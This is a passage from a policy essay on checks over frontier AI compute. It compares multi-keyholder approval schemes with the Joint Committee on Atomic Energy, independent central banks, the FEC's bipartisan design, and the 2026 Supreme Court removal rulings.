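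The committee's members were a bloc, in the sense used in the worked example of five keyholders. The partisan-balance requirement did not make their judgments independent, because Democrats and Republicans shared the same enthusiasm. Appointing keyholders from different parties would do little good if they all wanted more AI or all wanted less. It would probably help more to choose people with different reasons for caring about a request, such as a specialist in civil liberties and someone responsible for the electricity grid.

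Abolition did show that Congress could take back a power it had delegated, though it took thirty years. Congress also kept the best part of the arrangement by requiring, in the 1977 law, that the Secretary of Energy and the new nuclear regulator keep the ordinary committees "fully and currently informed." That duty remains in the U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees*, and Congress used the same words when it set up committees to oversee the intelligence agencies.

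### What Congress can no longer veto

Congress could not fully copy the joint committee today because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The executive branch had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a foreign student who had overstayed his visa, and the House reversed that decision under a law that let either chamber do so by its own vote. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The Congressional Research Service notes that this ended vetoes by simple resolution, which one chamber passes, and by concurrent resolution, which both pass without the president.

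Under the ruling, Congress could not pass a law that lets the executive approve a large block of compute unless a committee or one chamber objects. In 1991 the Court also struck down a board of nine members of Congress who could veto decisions of the authority running Washington's airports. It would probably also strike down a law giving a congressional committee its own cryptographic key. That is a serious obstacle in the United States to using a legislative key as a safeguard against a president who wants to misuse AI.

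Congress can still require advance notice and a waiting period, refuse funding, or pass a law to stop a particular use of compute. But the president can veto that law, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so any 34 senators can block the override. Before 1983, a law could have let 218 representatives halt an approval.

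Congress could get around this by requiring that certain very large uses of compute stay locked until a new law approves them. Either chamber could then block a use by not voting for it. This would satisfy *Chadha*, because every approval would go through both chambers and the president, but it would be far too slow for routine requests. It might suit a handful of decisions on the scale of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb.

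### Dahl's case against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought nuclear weapons were the hardest case for democracy. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), he set out the argument, going back to Plato, that the people with the most knowledge and virtue should rule, which he called guardianship. He took it seriously because nuclear strategy is complicated, most voters know little about it, and a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people. Dahl also believed that the United States had already drifted toward guardianship, since a few officials and advisers were making nuclear policy with little public control.

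He rejected it mainly because good decisions about nuclear weapons need moral judgment as well as technical skill. A physicist has no special authority on whether it is acceptable to threaten a city to prevent a war, or how much risk of catastrophe a country should accept to make defeat less likely. Even the technical knowledge is more limited than it appears, because nobody has ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and each specialist understands only part of the problem. People with unchecked power may also come to serve themselves, and the public would have no safe way to replace them.

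The documents from 1949 support Dahl's argument about the limits of expertise. The General Advisory Committee knew more about bombs than almost anyone, but its main reasons for advising against the hydrogen bomb concerned the killing of civilians and world opinion. Smyth, a physicist, told Truman that after eight years of thinking about such questions he was "keenly aware of my lack of special competence in this field."

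Truman did not necessarily judge better than they did. Dahl denied that experts have a special right to decide, but he knew that this doesn't make voters or politicians any better informed. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he proposed giving groups of ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, the time and help to learn about a subject. Each "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand people would study one issue for about a year, question specialists and then announce its conclusions. It would advise elected bodies without replacing them. He thought its verdict would deserve respect because it would approximate what the whole public would think if it had the same chance to learn.

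Governments have since tried smaller citizens' assemblies. For compute, such a body seems best suited to setting general rules, such as whether keyholders should ever approve AI agents that compile files on journalists. Individual requests would be harder, since many would involve secrets that a thousand people could not keep, and some would need an answer within days. Officials could also ignore an advisory verdict, as Truman did when he overruled eight of the country's leading scientists without having to explain himself.

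### Scarry and the president's sole authority

The power to use nuclear weapons is even more concentrated than the power to develop them. An American president can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of Congress, the cabinet or the military command. Locks and two-person rules prevent a general or a submarine crew from firing without permission, but they don't require anyone else to approve the president's decision. Copying these locks for AI compute would protect the chips from thieves and rogue employees, but it wouldn't address the main problem, which is an elected leader who abuses the system.

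Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that this arrangement is incompatible with democracy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which forces leaders to argue for a war in public before starting it. Scarry also reads the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, as spreading military power among the population, so that a leader who wants a war must persuade many citizens to fight, and they can refuse. Nuclear weapons remove both checks because one person can kill millions with the help of very few others.

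Her reading of the Second Amendment is unusual, but the point about refusal doesn't depend on it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI-enabled coups for much the same reason.

Defenders of sole presidential authority reply that deterrence depends on speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine sooner. If the president had to wait for a vote, an enemy might hope to destroy the government or its missiles before anyone could retaliate, and would have more reason to attack. This argument is strongest for retaliation by land-based missiles, which an enemy could destroy in their silos, and weaker for submarines, which can survive a first strike and fire later.

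The case for letting the president decide alone is weaker when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons, because there would often be time to consult. In 2016 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Congress did not pass it. Opponents of such limits argue that American allies rely on the threat of first use to deter an invasion, and that the threat would be less believable if it needed congressional approval.

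The argument from speed applies to very few compute requests. A company can usually wait a week to start a training run that will last for months, and so can a government that wants AI agents to check welfare claims. An exception would be AI that defends hospitals or power stations against a cyberattack already under way, where a delay could let the attack succeed. Keyholders could approve such defense in advance, within set limits, and still require several signatures for everything else.

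## Central banks as a model of insulated authority

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, sets interest rates, and the president has no legal power to do so. Brookings' *Why is the Federal Reserve independent* (2025) explains that the Fed can set rates without interference from Congress or the White House, even when politicians publicly object. The Fed also funds itself, so Congress can't put pressure on it through an annual budget.

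Many democracies have independent central banks, and those who want to insulate the people who authorize AI compute from voters are likely to cite them. But the case for independent central banks is more specific than a general trust in experts, and only part of it applies to compute.

### The commitment argument

Governments can reduce unemployment for a while by cutting interest rates and letting inflation rise, but only if people don't expect the inflation. Workers who expected stable prices have agreed to wages that now buy less, so labor is cheaper for employers and they hire more. Once workers notice, they demand raises, and unemployment returns to its old level while inflation stays high. A government can time this so that unemployment falls before an election and inflation rises after it.

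But voters and firms that expect a government to inflate will raise wages and prices in advance. The government then gets the inflation without the extra jobs, and keeping inflation low at that point would cause a recession. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977 and later won a Nobel Prize partly for it. Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), a summary for the public, stresses that the argument doesn't depend on selfish politicians. Even a government that wants exactly what its citizens want will be tempted to break its promise once people have relied on it.

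Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, expressed this as a cost that the government tries to minimize in each period:

cost = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures the harm from inflation, and b measures the benefit of a surprise. Suppose a is 1, b is 4 and inflation is in percent. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing b/a, or 4%. If people expected zero, its loss would be 8 − 16 = −8, which is a gain. But people can work this out, so they expect 4%, the surprise disappears, and the loss is 8. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, the loss would be 0, so having the power to surprise people makes everyone worse off.

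A government might keep a promise of zero inflation to protect its reputation. Suppose that it loses the public's trust for one period if it breaks the promise. It gains 8 now and loses 8 in the next period, so it will break the promise if it values the next period even slightly less than this one. It can still make a weaker promise that people will believe. If it values the next period 90% as much as this one, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.2%. If it values the next period only half as much, perhaps because it may lose office, the figure is 1.3%.

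Apart from elections, governments are tempted to create inflation because it reduces the real value of what they owe. Barro and Gordon calculated that with US public debt at about $1 trillion in 1981, each 1% of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

Kydland and Prescott considered fixed rules that would be hard to change, but such rules can't respond well to unexpected events, and neither could fixed rules written into AI chips, as some have proposed. New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro countries instead delegated monetary policy to officials and gave them the goal of keeping prices stable. These officials don't run for office, so they have less to gain from a short boom, and high inflation would damage their reputations.

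### Does independence reduce inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The inflation averages cover 1955 to 1988, according to *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, Macmillan's textbook chart of the data. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so independence seemed to reduce inflation without raising unemployment.

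Public hatred of inflation may explain both central bank independence and low inflation, since a public that hates inflation would protect its central bank and punish politicians who let prices rise. Germany is the usual example, because of its hyperinflation in 1923. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that studies linking independence to low inflation may have found only the immediate reason for low inflation and missed the underlying one. It also questions how researchers turn legal provisions into numerical scores, and points out that some samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. A country with a fixed rate has little control over inflation, however independent its central bank is.

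If the Fed's independence depends mostly on public attitudes, a country that gave its compute keyholders the same legal protections might gain very little. The keyholders would also need a public that got angry when a government tried to bypass them.

Newer evidence comes from the United States alone. For *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 personal interactions with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. These interactions don't prove pressure, since a president may simply want advice during a recession. Drechsel therefore built the analysis around a case with a well-documented motive. Nixon wanted lower interest rates to help him win the 1972 election. He met the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, and Burns reportedly gave in.

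Drechsel defines political pressure as a rise in these contacts together with lower interest rates and higher prices, and counts late 1971 as a major instance. In the model, ten extra contacts in a quarter, with interest rates initially one percentage point lower, left prices about 4% higher after several years. Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7% over a decade. Output showed little sign of rising, and unemployment didn't change.

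The method assumes that prices rise at first, so the findings are how much they rose, how long the increase lasted, and the lack of any benefit. Drechsel got similar results after adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. The study depends heavily on two presidents, and its estimates of when pressure occurred are very uncertain outside the 1960s and 1970s. But it is better evidence than a comparison of 16 countries because it shows what happened to one central bank when a president pressured it.

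Ordinary interest rate cuts raised economic activity in Drechsel's model, but political pressure did not. One likely reason is that people can see the pressure and expect more inflation because of it, which cancels the benefit.

### When a democracy may delegate

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks which powers a democracy can properly give to people it can't vote out. He argues that the better reason to delegate power is that politicians can't credibly commit to a policy the public wants. Expertise isn't a sufficient reason, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians.

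Even that is not enough, because commitment problems exist throughout government. For instance, a government that promises a tax break for investment will be tempted to withdraw it once companies have built their factories. Yet voters don't let independent agencies set taxes. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Tucker says the public doesn't want such agencies to make big choices about distribution or basic values.

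The book therefore sets seven conditions, all of which must hold. Money and Banking reprints them in *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*. Tucker wrote them for central banks and regulators, but they apply quite naturally to a body that authorizes frontier AI compute.

**A commitment problem.** Compute passes this test most clearly. Suppose a government promises that the AI agents checking welfare claims will never compile files on journalists. The promise is easy to make while designing the system, but much harder to keep a month before a close election, when the agents are already running and the government has the data. Keyholders who don't depend on the election have less reason to let the government break its promise.

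The comparison with inflation is imperfect, though. Surprise inflation stops working once people expect it, so a government has a selfish reason to limit its own power. Surveillance can still work when its targets expect it, and may even frighten them into silence. A government that plans to abuse AI therefore gains nothing by creating independent keyholders. The parties might still agree to create them as insurance, as long as each fears what the other would do in office.

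Tucker wants an insulated authority to have a specified goal that the legislature can monitor. A central bank's goal might be 2% inflation, which anyone can check against published statistics. Nobody has an equivalent for "safe and legitimate use of AI." A legislature could set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, but no one could tell whether the keyholders had kept the risk below it.

Vague goals also weaken insulation. A president can't change policy much by appointing sympathetic people if they still have to meet a precise goal. But if keyholders had to approve whatever serves "the public interest," new appointees could reverse the policy without the president dismissing or threatening anyone.

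**Settled public preferences.** Almost nobody campaigns for high and volatile inflation. People disagree much more about frontier AI, since some want to stop the largest training runs and others want their country to finish them first. Compute authorization as a whole therefore fails this test. A few prohibitions might pass, such as bans on using AI to spy on political opponents or rig elections, because agreement on those would be easier to find.

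Central banks have tools that are likely to work. They have used interest rates for a long time, and outside economists can judge the results. Multiparty approval of training runs has no prototype yet. Outside researchers could assess the keyholders' decisions, but only if they could see the evidence.

**An independent agency shouldn't make big choices about distribution, values or political power.** Authorizing compute fails this test badly. Interest rates do move money between savers and borrowers, but that is a side effect of a decision about the whole economy. A keyholder who approves one company's training run and refuses its rival's picks a winner directly. Tucker also says that independent agencies shouldn't be able to impose ruinous fines, and a refusal could be just as ruinous for a company that had borrowed heavily to build a data center. Keyholders would also make big choices about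 values and political power when they decided how much risk everyone else must accept, and whether a government may have tools that could make it much more powerful than its opponents.

**Effective oversight by the legislature.** Tucker expects legislators to check how well officials are doing and whether delegating to them still makes sense. That is hard when the evidence is secret. He calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime because supervisors insist they can't publish what they know about a bank, so legislators can't hold them to account until a bank fails. Keyholders would be hard to oversee for the same reason, because they would see trade secrets and military plans. A body like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could partly solve this if its members were more skeptical than that committee's were.

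An insulated official needs a motive other than reelection, and Tucker hopes it will be the desire for a good professional and public reputation. Central bankers can get credit for low inflation, but a keyholder's greatest success might be preventing an abuse, which few people would notice. The people best able to appreciate it might work for the companies whose requests the keyholder had refused.

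The seven conditions don't cover whether officials can reverse their mistakes. A central bank that raises interest rates too far can lower them a few weeks later, but keyholders who approve the training of a dangerous model can't take back the copies if someone steals it. Tucker counts trial and error among the values of democratic government, and officials who can't correct their errors have less claim to be insulated from voters.

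### A narrower job for keyholders

Tucker distinguishes flawed delegations that a legislature could fix from those it could not. If a job can't meet his conditions for delegation, giving it to an independent agency creates a lasting legitimacy problem, and elected politicians should keep it. Deciding whether a frontier training run is worth the risk looks like such a job.

Tucker also recognizes the fair judgment of individual cases as a reason for insulation, although it can't justify letting the same officials write the rules. For part of the work, a legislature could forbid specific uses of compute and leave keyholders to decide whether a request breaks the law. The keyholders would then resemble judges more than central bankers. They wouldn't need a numerical target and would have much less room to choose who benefits.

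This limits the keyholders' discretion but also what they can prevent, because a legislature can't list every abuse in advance. For independent agencies, Tucker proposes settling beforehand what happens when they reach the limits of their powers in an emergency. He says only elected politicians may extend those powers, and officials should consult them before doing something legal that nobody had imagined when the law passed. For keyholders, that consultation would be risky if the emergency were an abuse by the same politicians, so a safer rule would let keyholders refuse a request without consulting anyone but require them to consult before approving one.

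Some of Tucker's design advice suits keyholders of either kind. Members should have equal votes and long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to appoint a group of allies. Staggered terms alone wouldn't prevent that. If five keyholders served ten-year terms and one seat came open every two years, a president would fill two seats in a four-year term, one short of control under a 3-of-5 rule. A president who served two terms would fill four. Requiring another elected body to confirm each appointment helps, but not if the president's party controls that body too.

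### Independence at the pleasure of Congress

Lawrence Summers, who coauthored the 1993 comparison, had doubts about central bank independence by 2017. In an exchange that Tucker quotes, he said that the commitment argument had lost its force because the main problem was now too little inflation. He also thought that central banks had moved into matters that democracies normally leave to elected politicians, and that independence in its current form might no longer be justifiable.

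Tucker replies that politicians would have found it hard to provide the stimulus that economies needed after the 2008 financial crisis, because low interest rates were unpopular with savers, who tend to vote, and people wouldn't have trusted politicians not to inflate away the government's debt. He also argues on constitutional grounds that keeping the money supply out of the elected executive's control protects the legislature's power over taxes, since an executive that controlled it could in effect raise a tax through inflation without asking the legislature.

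This constitutional argument may fit compute better than the one about inflation, because Congress also pays for the officials and soldiers whom AI could let a president do without. But it doesn't follow that unelected experts should authorize its use, and Tucker accepts that much still depends on how the institution is designed.

Critics also doubt that the Fed is as independent as its defenders suggest. In *The Myth of Independence*, Binder and Spindel argue that Congress repeatedly changed the Fed's powers and governance in response to crises such as the Great Depression. They describe a cycle of crisis, blame and reform. After the 2008 crisis, for example, Congress gave the Fed a larger role in keeping the financial system stable but moved consumer protection to a new agency. According to a review from the Cato Institute, Congress revisited the Federal Reserve Act 19 times between its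 passage in 1913 and 2010, or about once every five years.

They also think the usual theory of independence comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when central banks were fighting inflation. For much of history, falling prices were the more common problem. Their account means that the Fed keeps its freedom only while enough politicians want it to. This doesn't refute Drechsel, since Congress can rewrite the law every few years and still leave a chairman free to refuse a president's requests in the meantime.

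The Fed's current chairman, Kevin Warsh, acknowledged this before a House committee in July 2026. Asked whether he worked for President Trump, he said the Fed was independent and told the members, "Our independence came from you," according to IANS's *I'd continue to do my job* (2026). Presidents can test that independence too. In November, ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that the White House was still trying to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook, whom the Supreme Court had allowed to stay during her legal challenge.

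Compute keyholders would probably go through the same cycle, but with less political support. According to the Law & Liberty review of Binder and Spindel's book, the Fed's network of supporters around the country has helped preserve its structure. New keyholders would have no such network and no record to defend. Congress has had more than a century to repair the Fed after its failures, but it might well rewrite or abolish a compute scheme after the keyholders' first serious mistake or first unpopular refusal in a crisis.

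## Bipartisan commissions, the Federal Election Commission and the 2026 removal rulings

Congress can also keep one party from controlling an agency by giving seats to both parties and letting each watch the other. A compute scheme could copy this by giving some keys to the governing party and some to the opposition. This wouldn't require neutral keyholders, who may be hard to find.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the rules on money in federal campaigns, takes this idea further than most American agencies. By October 2026, most of its seats were empty, so it could not enforce anything. That June, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire at will commissioners like those at the Federal Trade Commission, which weakens bipartisan commissions across the government.

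### How the election commission decides

The FEC has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. The commission needs four votes to open an investigation, find a violation, sue, or issue an advisory opinion telling a campaign how the law applies. When each party holds three seats, neither can take any of these steps without at least one vote from the other.

A limit on party seats is much weaker without the four-vote rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices monopolies and consumer fraud, has five seats and allows one party to hold at most three, but it can act by simple majority. Three members from the president's party can therefore always outvote the other two. The opposition members can see what the majority is doing and object in public, but they can't block it as opposition members of the FEC can.

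When someone accuses a campaign of breaking the law, the FEC's lawyers recommend whether to pursue the case. If the commissioners split 3–3, they usually dismiss it. The accuser can ask a federal court to overturn the dismissal. Since 2018, however, the federal appeals court in Washington has mostly refused to review dismissals in which the commissioners who blocked the case cited prosecutorial discretion, meaning they judged the case not worth pursuing.

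Congress at first chose four of the six commissioners. The Supreme Court ended that in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), because the Constitution lets the president, with the Senate's consent, appoint senior officials who enforce federal law. Congress could not appoint federal compute keyholders for the same reason. After *Buckley*, presidents customarily filled the opposition's seats from a list provided by that party's leaders in Congress, according to Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*, though no law required this.

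### Measuring deadlock

Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, published the report *Dysfunction and Deadlock* as she left the FEC in 2017. It found that commissioners had deadlocked on 2.9% of substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006, and on about 30% in those closed in 2016. This roughly tenfold rise is hard to dismiss, even though Ravel was a critic of her Republican colleagues and comparing two single years can exaggerate a trend.

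A commission's deadlock rate can vary widely depending on what is counted. Suppose the commissioners close 100 cases in a year. In 80 of them they vote once and agree. In the other 20 they vote five times each, and three of the five votes end 3–3. Deadlocks then occur in 20% of all cases, 100% of contested cases and 33% of votes (60 of 180). If the commissioners also take 420 unanimous votes on routine business, the rate across all votes falls to 10%.

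A defender of the FEC can therefore accurately quote the rate for all votes, and a critic the rate for contested cases. The contested cases matter more for judging a compute scheme, because keyholders might approve hundreds of ordinary jobs unanimously and still deadlock every time a government wanted to use AI against its opponents.

### Failure to enforce or mutual protection

Campaign finance reformers see the deadlocks as a failure to enforce the law. A campaign that can count on three commissioners to vote in its favor has little reason to obey a rule it dislikes, and the commission has routinely deadlocked in cases that either party considered critical.

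The parties, however, value the power to check each other, as Executive Functions explains, and neither would have accepted a campaign regulator that a president from the other party could direct. On this reading, the commission worked as its designers intended. Letting one party decide which campaigns to investigate might have been worse than letting some violations go unpunished.

A veto by three commissioners defeated the law if the evidence was strong and they were protecting an ally, but it prevented an abuse if the case rested on a strained reading of the law. A count of deadlocks can't distinguish between these two situations. It would be more useful to compare how often commissioners reject the staff's advice when the accused belongs to their own party and when the accused belongs to the other one.

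Even the favorable reading leaves out the public. Two parties that can protect each other from unfair enforcement can also block fair enforcement, and voters who want both parties to obey the law have no seat of their own. A compute scheme with party keyholders would also leave these voters unrepresented. If a government wanted AI agents to watch a small group that both parties disliked, neither party's keyholders would have much reason to refuse.

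### Do balance requirements change who gets appointed?

Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel studied 578 appointees to 23 agencies under seven presidents in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018) and found that partisan-balance requirements substantially changed the agencies' ideological makeup. The requirements would do little if presidents could easily fill the opposition's seats with people who agree with them. Feinstein and Hemel argue that this is now difficult because the parties have sorted themselves by ideology, so presidents have trouble finding conservative Democrats or liberal Republicans to appoint.

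This is encouraging for a compute scheme in a polarized country, but it only describes people whom presidents appointed. A president can also leave the opposition's seats empty. The usual requirement limits how many seats one party may hold but reserves none for the other, so a five-seat commission with two Republicans and three vacancies complies.

A president could also gain a fourth vote without exceeding the limit of three commissioners from one party by appointing an ally who is formally an independent. Steven Walther, a longtime FEC commissioner, was formally an independent, although Senate Democrats had recommended him.

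### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and he accused them of none of these. He told them their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the same removal protection after Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner.

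In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, and that the president must be able to fire officials who enforce the law because they use that power on the president's behalf. Roberts quoted James Madison's "chain of dependence," in which the lowest officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community. In his view, if Congress breaks the chain, voters can no longer tell whom to blame for a bad decision or remove the person responsible.

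This is a constitutional version of the argument for input legitimacy. Roberts also drew on Alexander Hamilton's warning that several people sharing executive power can hide their faults behind one another. A threshold rule has the same weakness, because when three of five keyholders approve a request that goes wrong, each can say the other two would have found another signature.

Roberts doubted that removal protection takes politics out of an agency. Officials whom the president can't fire tend to become more dependent on Congress, which defines their powers and usually sets their budgets. The Atomic Energy Commission's relationship with its joint committee supports his view. A compute keyholder protected from the president might still sign whatever the chair of a powerful committee wanted.

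The weakest link in the chain of dependence is the one between the president and voters. Voters have to settle many issues with one vote, and they can't punish a second-term president at the next election because the Constitution bars a third term. Many government requests for compute would also be secret, and voters can't blame anyone for a decision they don't know about.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the power the president had gained. Congress had let the independent agencies write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, perhaps because it thought the president would not control them, but now the president does. In Gorsuch's example, a business that has fallen out of favor might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a hostile rule from another and a prosecution from a third. Congress can't easily take the powers back, because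 the president can veto a bill that does so. Gorsuch wanted the courts to return lawmaking to Congress and trials to independent judges and juries.

The same could happen to a compute authority. Congress might create five independent keyholders, and a court might then strike down their protection from removal but leave their power over the chips intact. The president would then control a body that Congress had created to restrain presidents. Courts have usually removed the invalid protection and kept the rest of the law. In *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expects litigants to argue that some agencies should lose their powers along with the protection. Congress could settle the matter in advance by writing into the law that the keyholders' powers end if their protection does. It would also have to specify what happens to the chips then.

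Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution leaves Congress room to limit removals, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built the government on that understanding. The majority replied that long practice can't make an arrangement constitutional. It cited the legislative veto, which Congress had written into law nearly 300 times before the Court struck it down in *Chadha*.

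Her most important point for compute is that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. A president who can fire commissioners at will can get around a partisan-balance requirement by dismissing everyone from the opposing party. The president can also cut long terms short and fire members until only the chair remains.

### One-party boards and empty seats

Much of this had happened before the ruling. Piper's *Dismantling Independence*, a study for the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, counted 33 full-time federal boards and commissions, 23 of which had some partisan-balance requirement. Nine of those 23 had no members from the opposition party. Since Trump's return to office in 2025, the Senate had confirmed 12 new Republican members and no Democrats.

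Piper also counted 20 members with removal protection whom Trump had fired or tried to fire, across 12 of the 17 boards with such protection. A separate count came to 16 Democrats fired from 11 boards with partisan-balance requirements. The two counts probably overlap, since commissioners such as Slaughter seem to belong in both, so the combined total is probably less than 36.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which orders recalls of dangerous goods, went from five members to one. Trump fired its three Democrats in May 2025, and one of the two Republicans later resigned. The remaining commissioner, Peter Feldman, now holds all of the commission's authority and still issues safety standards and settles cases with companies. A compute law could prevent one person from holding all the authority by requiring a fixed number of signatures, even when seats are empty, and by forbidding keyholders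 to delegate their votes.

The Federal Election Commission needs a fixed number of votes to act, and it stopped working when it lost too many members. The law never protected its members from removal. Gorsuch noted in his *Slaughter* concurrence that this had generally made no difference in practice, but Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who had served for 23 years, and she did not challenge the firing in court. Other members left and were not replaced, and the commission has lacked its four-member quorum since the spring of 2025. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported in October that it was down to two members, shortly before midterm elections that forecasters expected to be the most expensive on record.

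The commission may soon regain its quorum. In November, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* that former commissioners had warned the Senate's majority leader that Democrats could block Trump's nominees "indefinitely." On December 1, a Senate committee voted along party lines to advance two of them, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who still needed the full Senate's approval, as Greenwood reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). If both join the two sitting members, the commission will have exactly four, so any one commissioner could block any enforcement action.

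### Deadlock when compute stops and when it continues

Deadlock at the FEC favors the accused because the campaign can carry on. A 3–3 split over compute could instead hurt the party seeking to use it, if the default were to stop.

Suppose six keyholders, three from each party, follow the FEC's 4-of-6 rule. The government asks for compute to compile files on journalists, and its own party's three keyholders always support it. If the compute stays off by default, the government needs one more signature. If each opposition keyholder has a 10% chance of wrongly signing, independently of the others, the government will get that signature 27% of the time. A 5-of-6 rule would require two opposition signatures and cut this to 2.8%. If the opposition's keyholders always vote together and err 10% of the time, the government will succeed 10% of the time under either rule. Party discipline therefore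 lowers the risk under the 4-of-6 rule, because the government needs only one defector.

Now suppose the agents keep running unless four keyholders vote to stop them. The opposition has only three keyholders, so the surveillance continues even if all three recognize the abuse.

The stopping default has its own victims, because the opposition can refuse even compute for tax collection or disease monitoring.

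| Event | Compute stops by default | Compute continues by default |
|---|---|---|
| 3–3 split over a government program | The program can't run, whether or not it is legitimate | The program runs, whether or not it is legitimate |
| 3–3 split over a company's training run | The company loses time and money | The run goes on despite any danger |
| Two seats are empty | Any one keyholder can block a request | Any one keyholder can prevent a halt |
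| Three seats are empty | Nobody can approve anything new | Nobody can halt anything |

The last two rows matter more after *Slaughter*. If compute continues by default, a president who fires the three opposition keyholders removes the only people likely to object, and nobody can reach the four votes needed for a halt. If compute stops by default, the same firings leave the president with three signatures, one short of the four needed to unlock the data center. The Senate would have to confirm a fourth friendly keyholder who belonged to another party or to none. The president could also frighten an opposition keyholder into signing, so the protection is far from complete. Still, a stopping default and a fixed number of signatures would seem to restrain an American president better than removal protection that the courts won't enforce.

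Even this depends on whether the partisan-balance requirement survives. The majority in *Slaughter* did not rule on such requirements, but Cleary Gottlieb expects courts to consider how they fit with a president's new freedom to fire.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, shows the danger of letting decisions stand when the body that reviews them cannot act. According to Piper, Trump's firings left the board without a quorum for several months while the administration made large cuts to the federal workforce. The dismissals took effect but the board could not decide the employees' appeals, so the government benefited from vacancies it had created.

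People will also look for ways to reverse a default outcome. Around 2021, Democrats on the FEC began refusing to supply the votes needed to close deadlocked cases or defend the commission in court. When the commission failed to appear, a judge could rule against it by default, and the accuser could then sue the accused group directly, even though the three commissioners couldn't start an investigation themselves. Compute keyholders would probably find similar openings, so the law should specify what happens when a request goes unanswered or a lawsuit goes undefended, as well as when a vote is tied.

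A designer could use both defaults, keeping compute off for uses that a government might turn against its opponents and on for ordinary commercial work that keyholders had already approved. Someone would have to classify each request, and the government should not classify its own requests.

### *Trump v. Cook*

On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to extend that ruling's reasoning to the Federal Reserve. In August 2025, a federal housing official had accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of mortgage fraud. Trump then tried to fire her, which no president had done to a Fed governor in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted 5–4 to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued.

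The Federal Reserve Act allows removal only "for cause." The majority held that this entitled Cook to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline to respond by. A social media post telling her to resign was not enough. The majority also held that courts may review a president's reasons, and that cause must be substantial. A judge should ask whether the alleged misconduct shows the governor is unfit, or whether the president just wants a more agreeable replacement. Otherwise presidents could use any misstep from a governor's past as a pretext, and governors would know that when they voted. The ruling didn't decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and it left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure.

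A law that allows keyholders to be removed only "for cause" may not help an official who has to leave immediately and wait years for a court to rule. Any country that wanted to protect a keyholder's vote on next week's request would also need to guarantee a hearing, review by a judge and the right to stay in office during the case.

The majority based its exception for the Fed on history, rather than on the economists' argument that central bank independence helps governments keep their promises about inflation. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and private stockholders, not the president, controlled most of their management. Hamilton had argued that even a suspicion of political control would damage a national bank's credit. Because the founding generation accepted independent banks alongside a single president, the majority concluded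 that the Constitution permits an independent Fed. The Fed is much more powerful than those banks were, but the majority thought it served the same principle of keeping politics out of monetary policy.

A compute authority can't make this argument, because the founders left no independent institution that it could claim as a predecessor. *Cook* protects the Fed because of its historical predecessors, so a new body can't qualify for the same protection through the importance of its work, even though presidential control of frontier AI may be just as dangerous as presidential control of interest rates.

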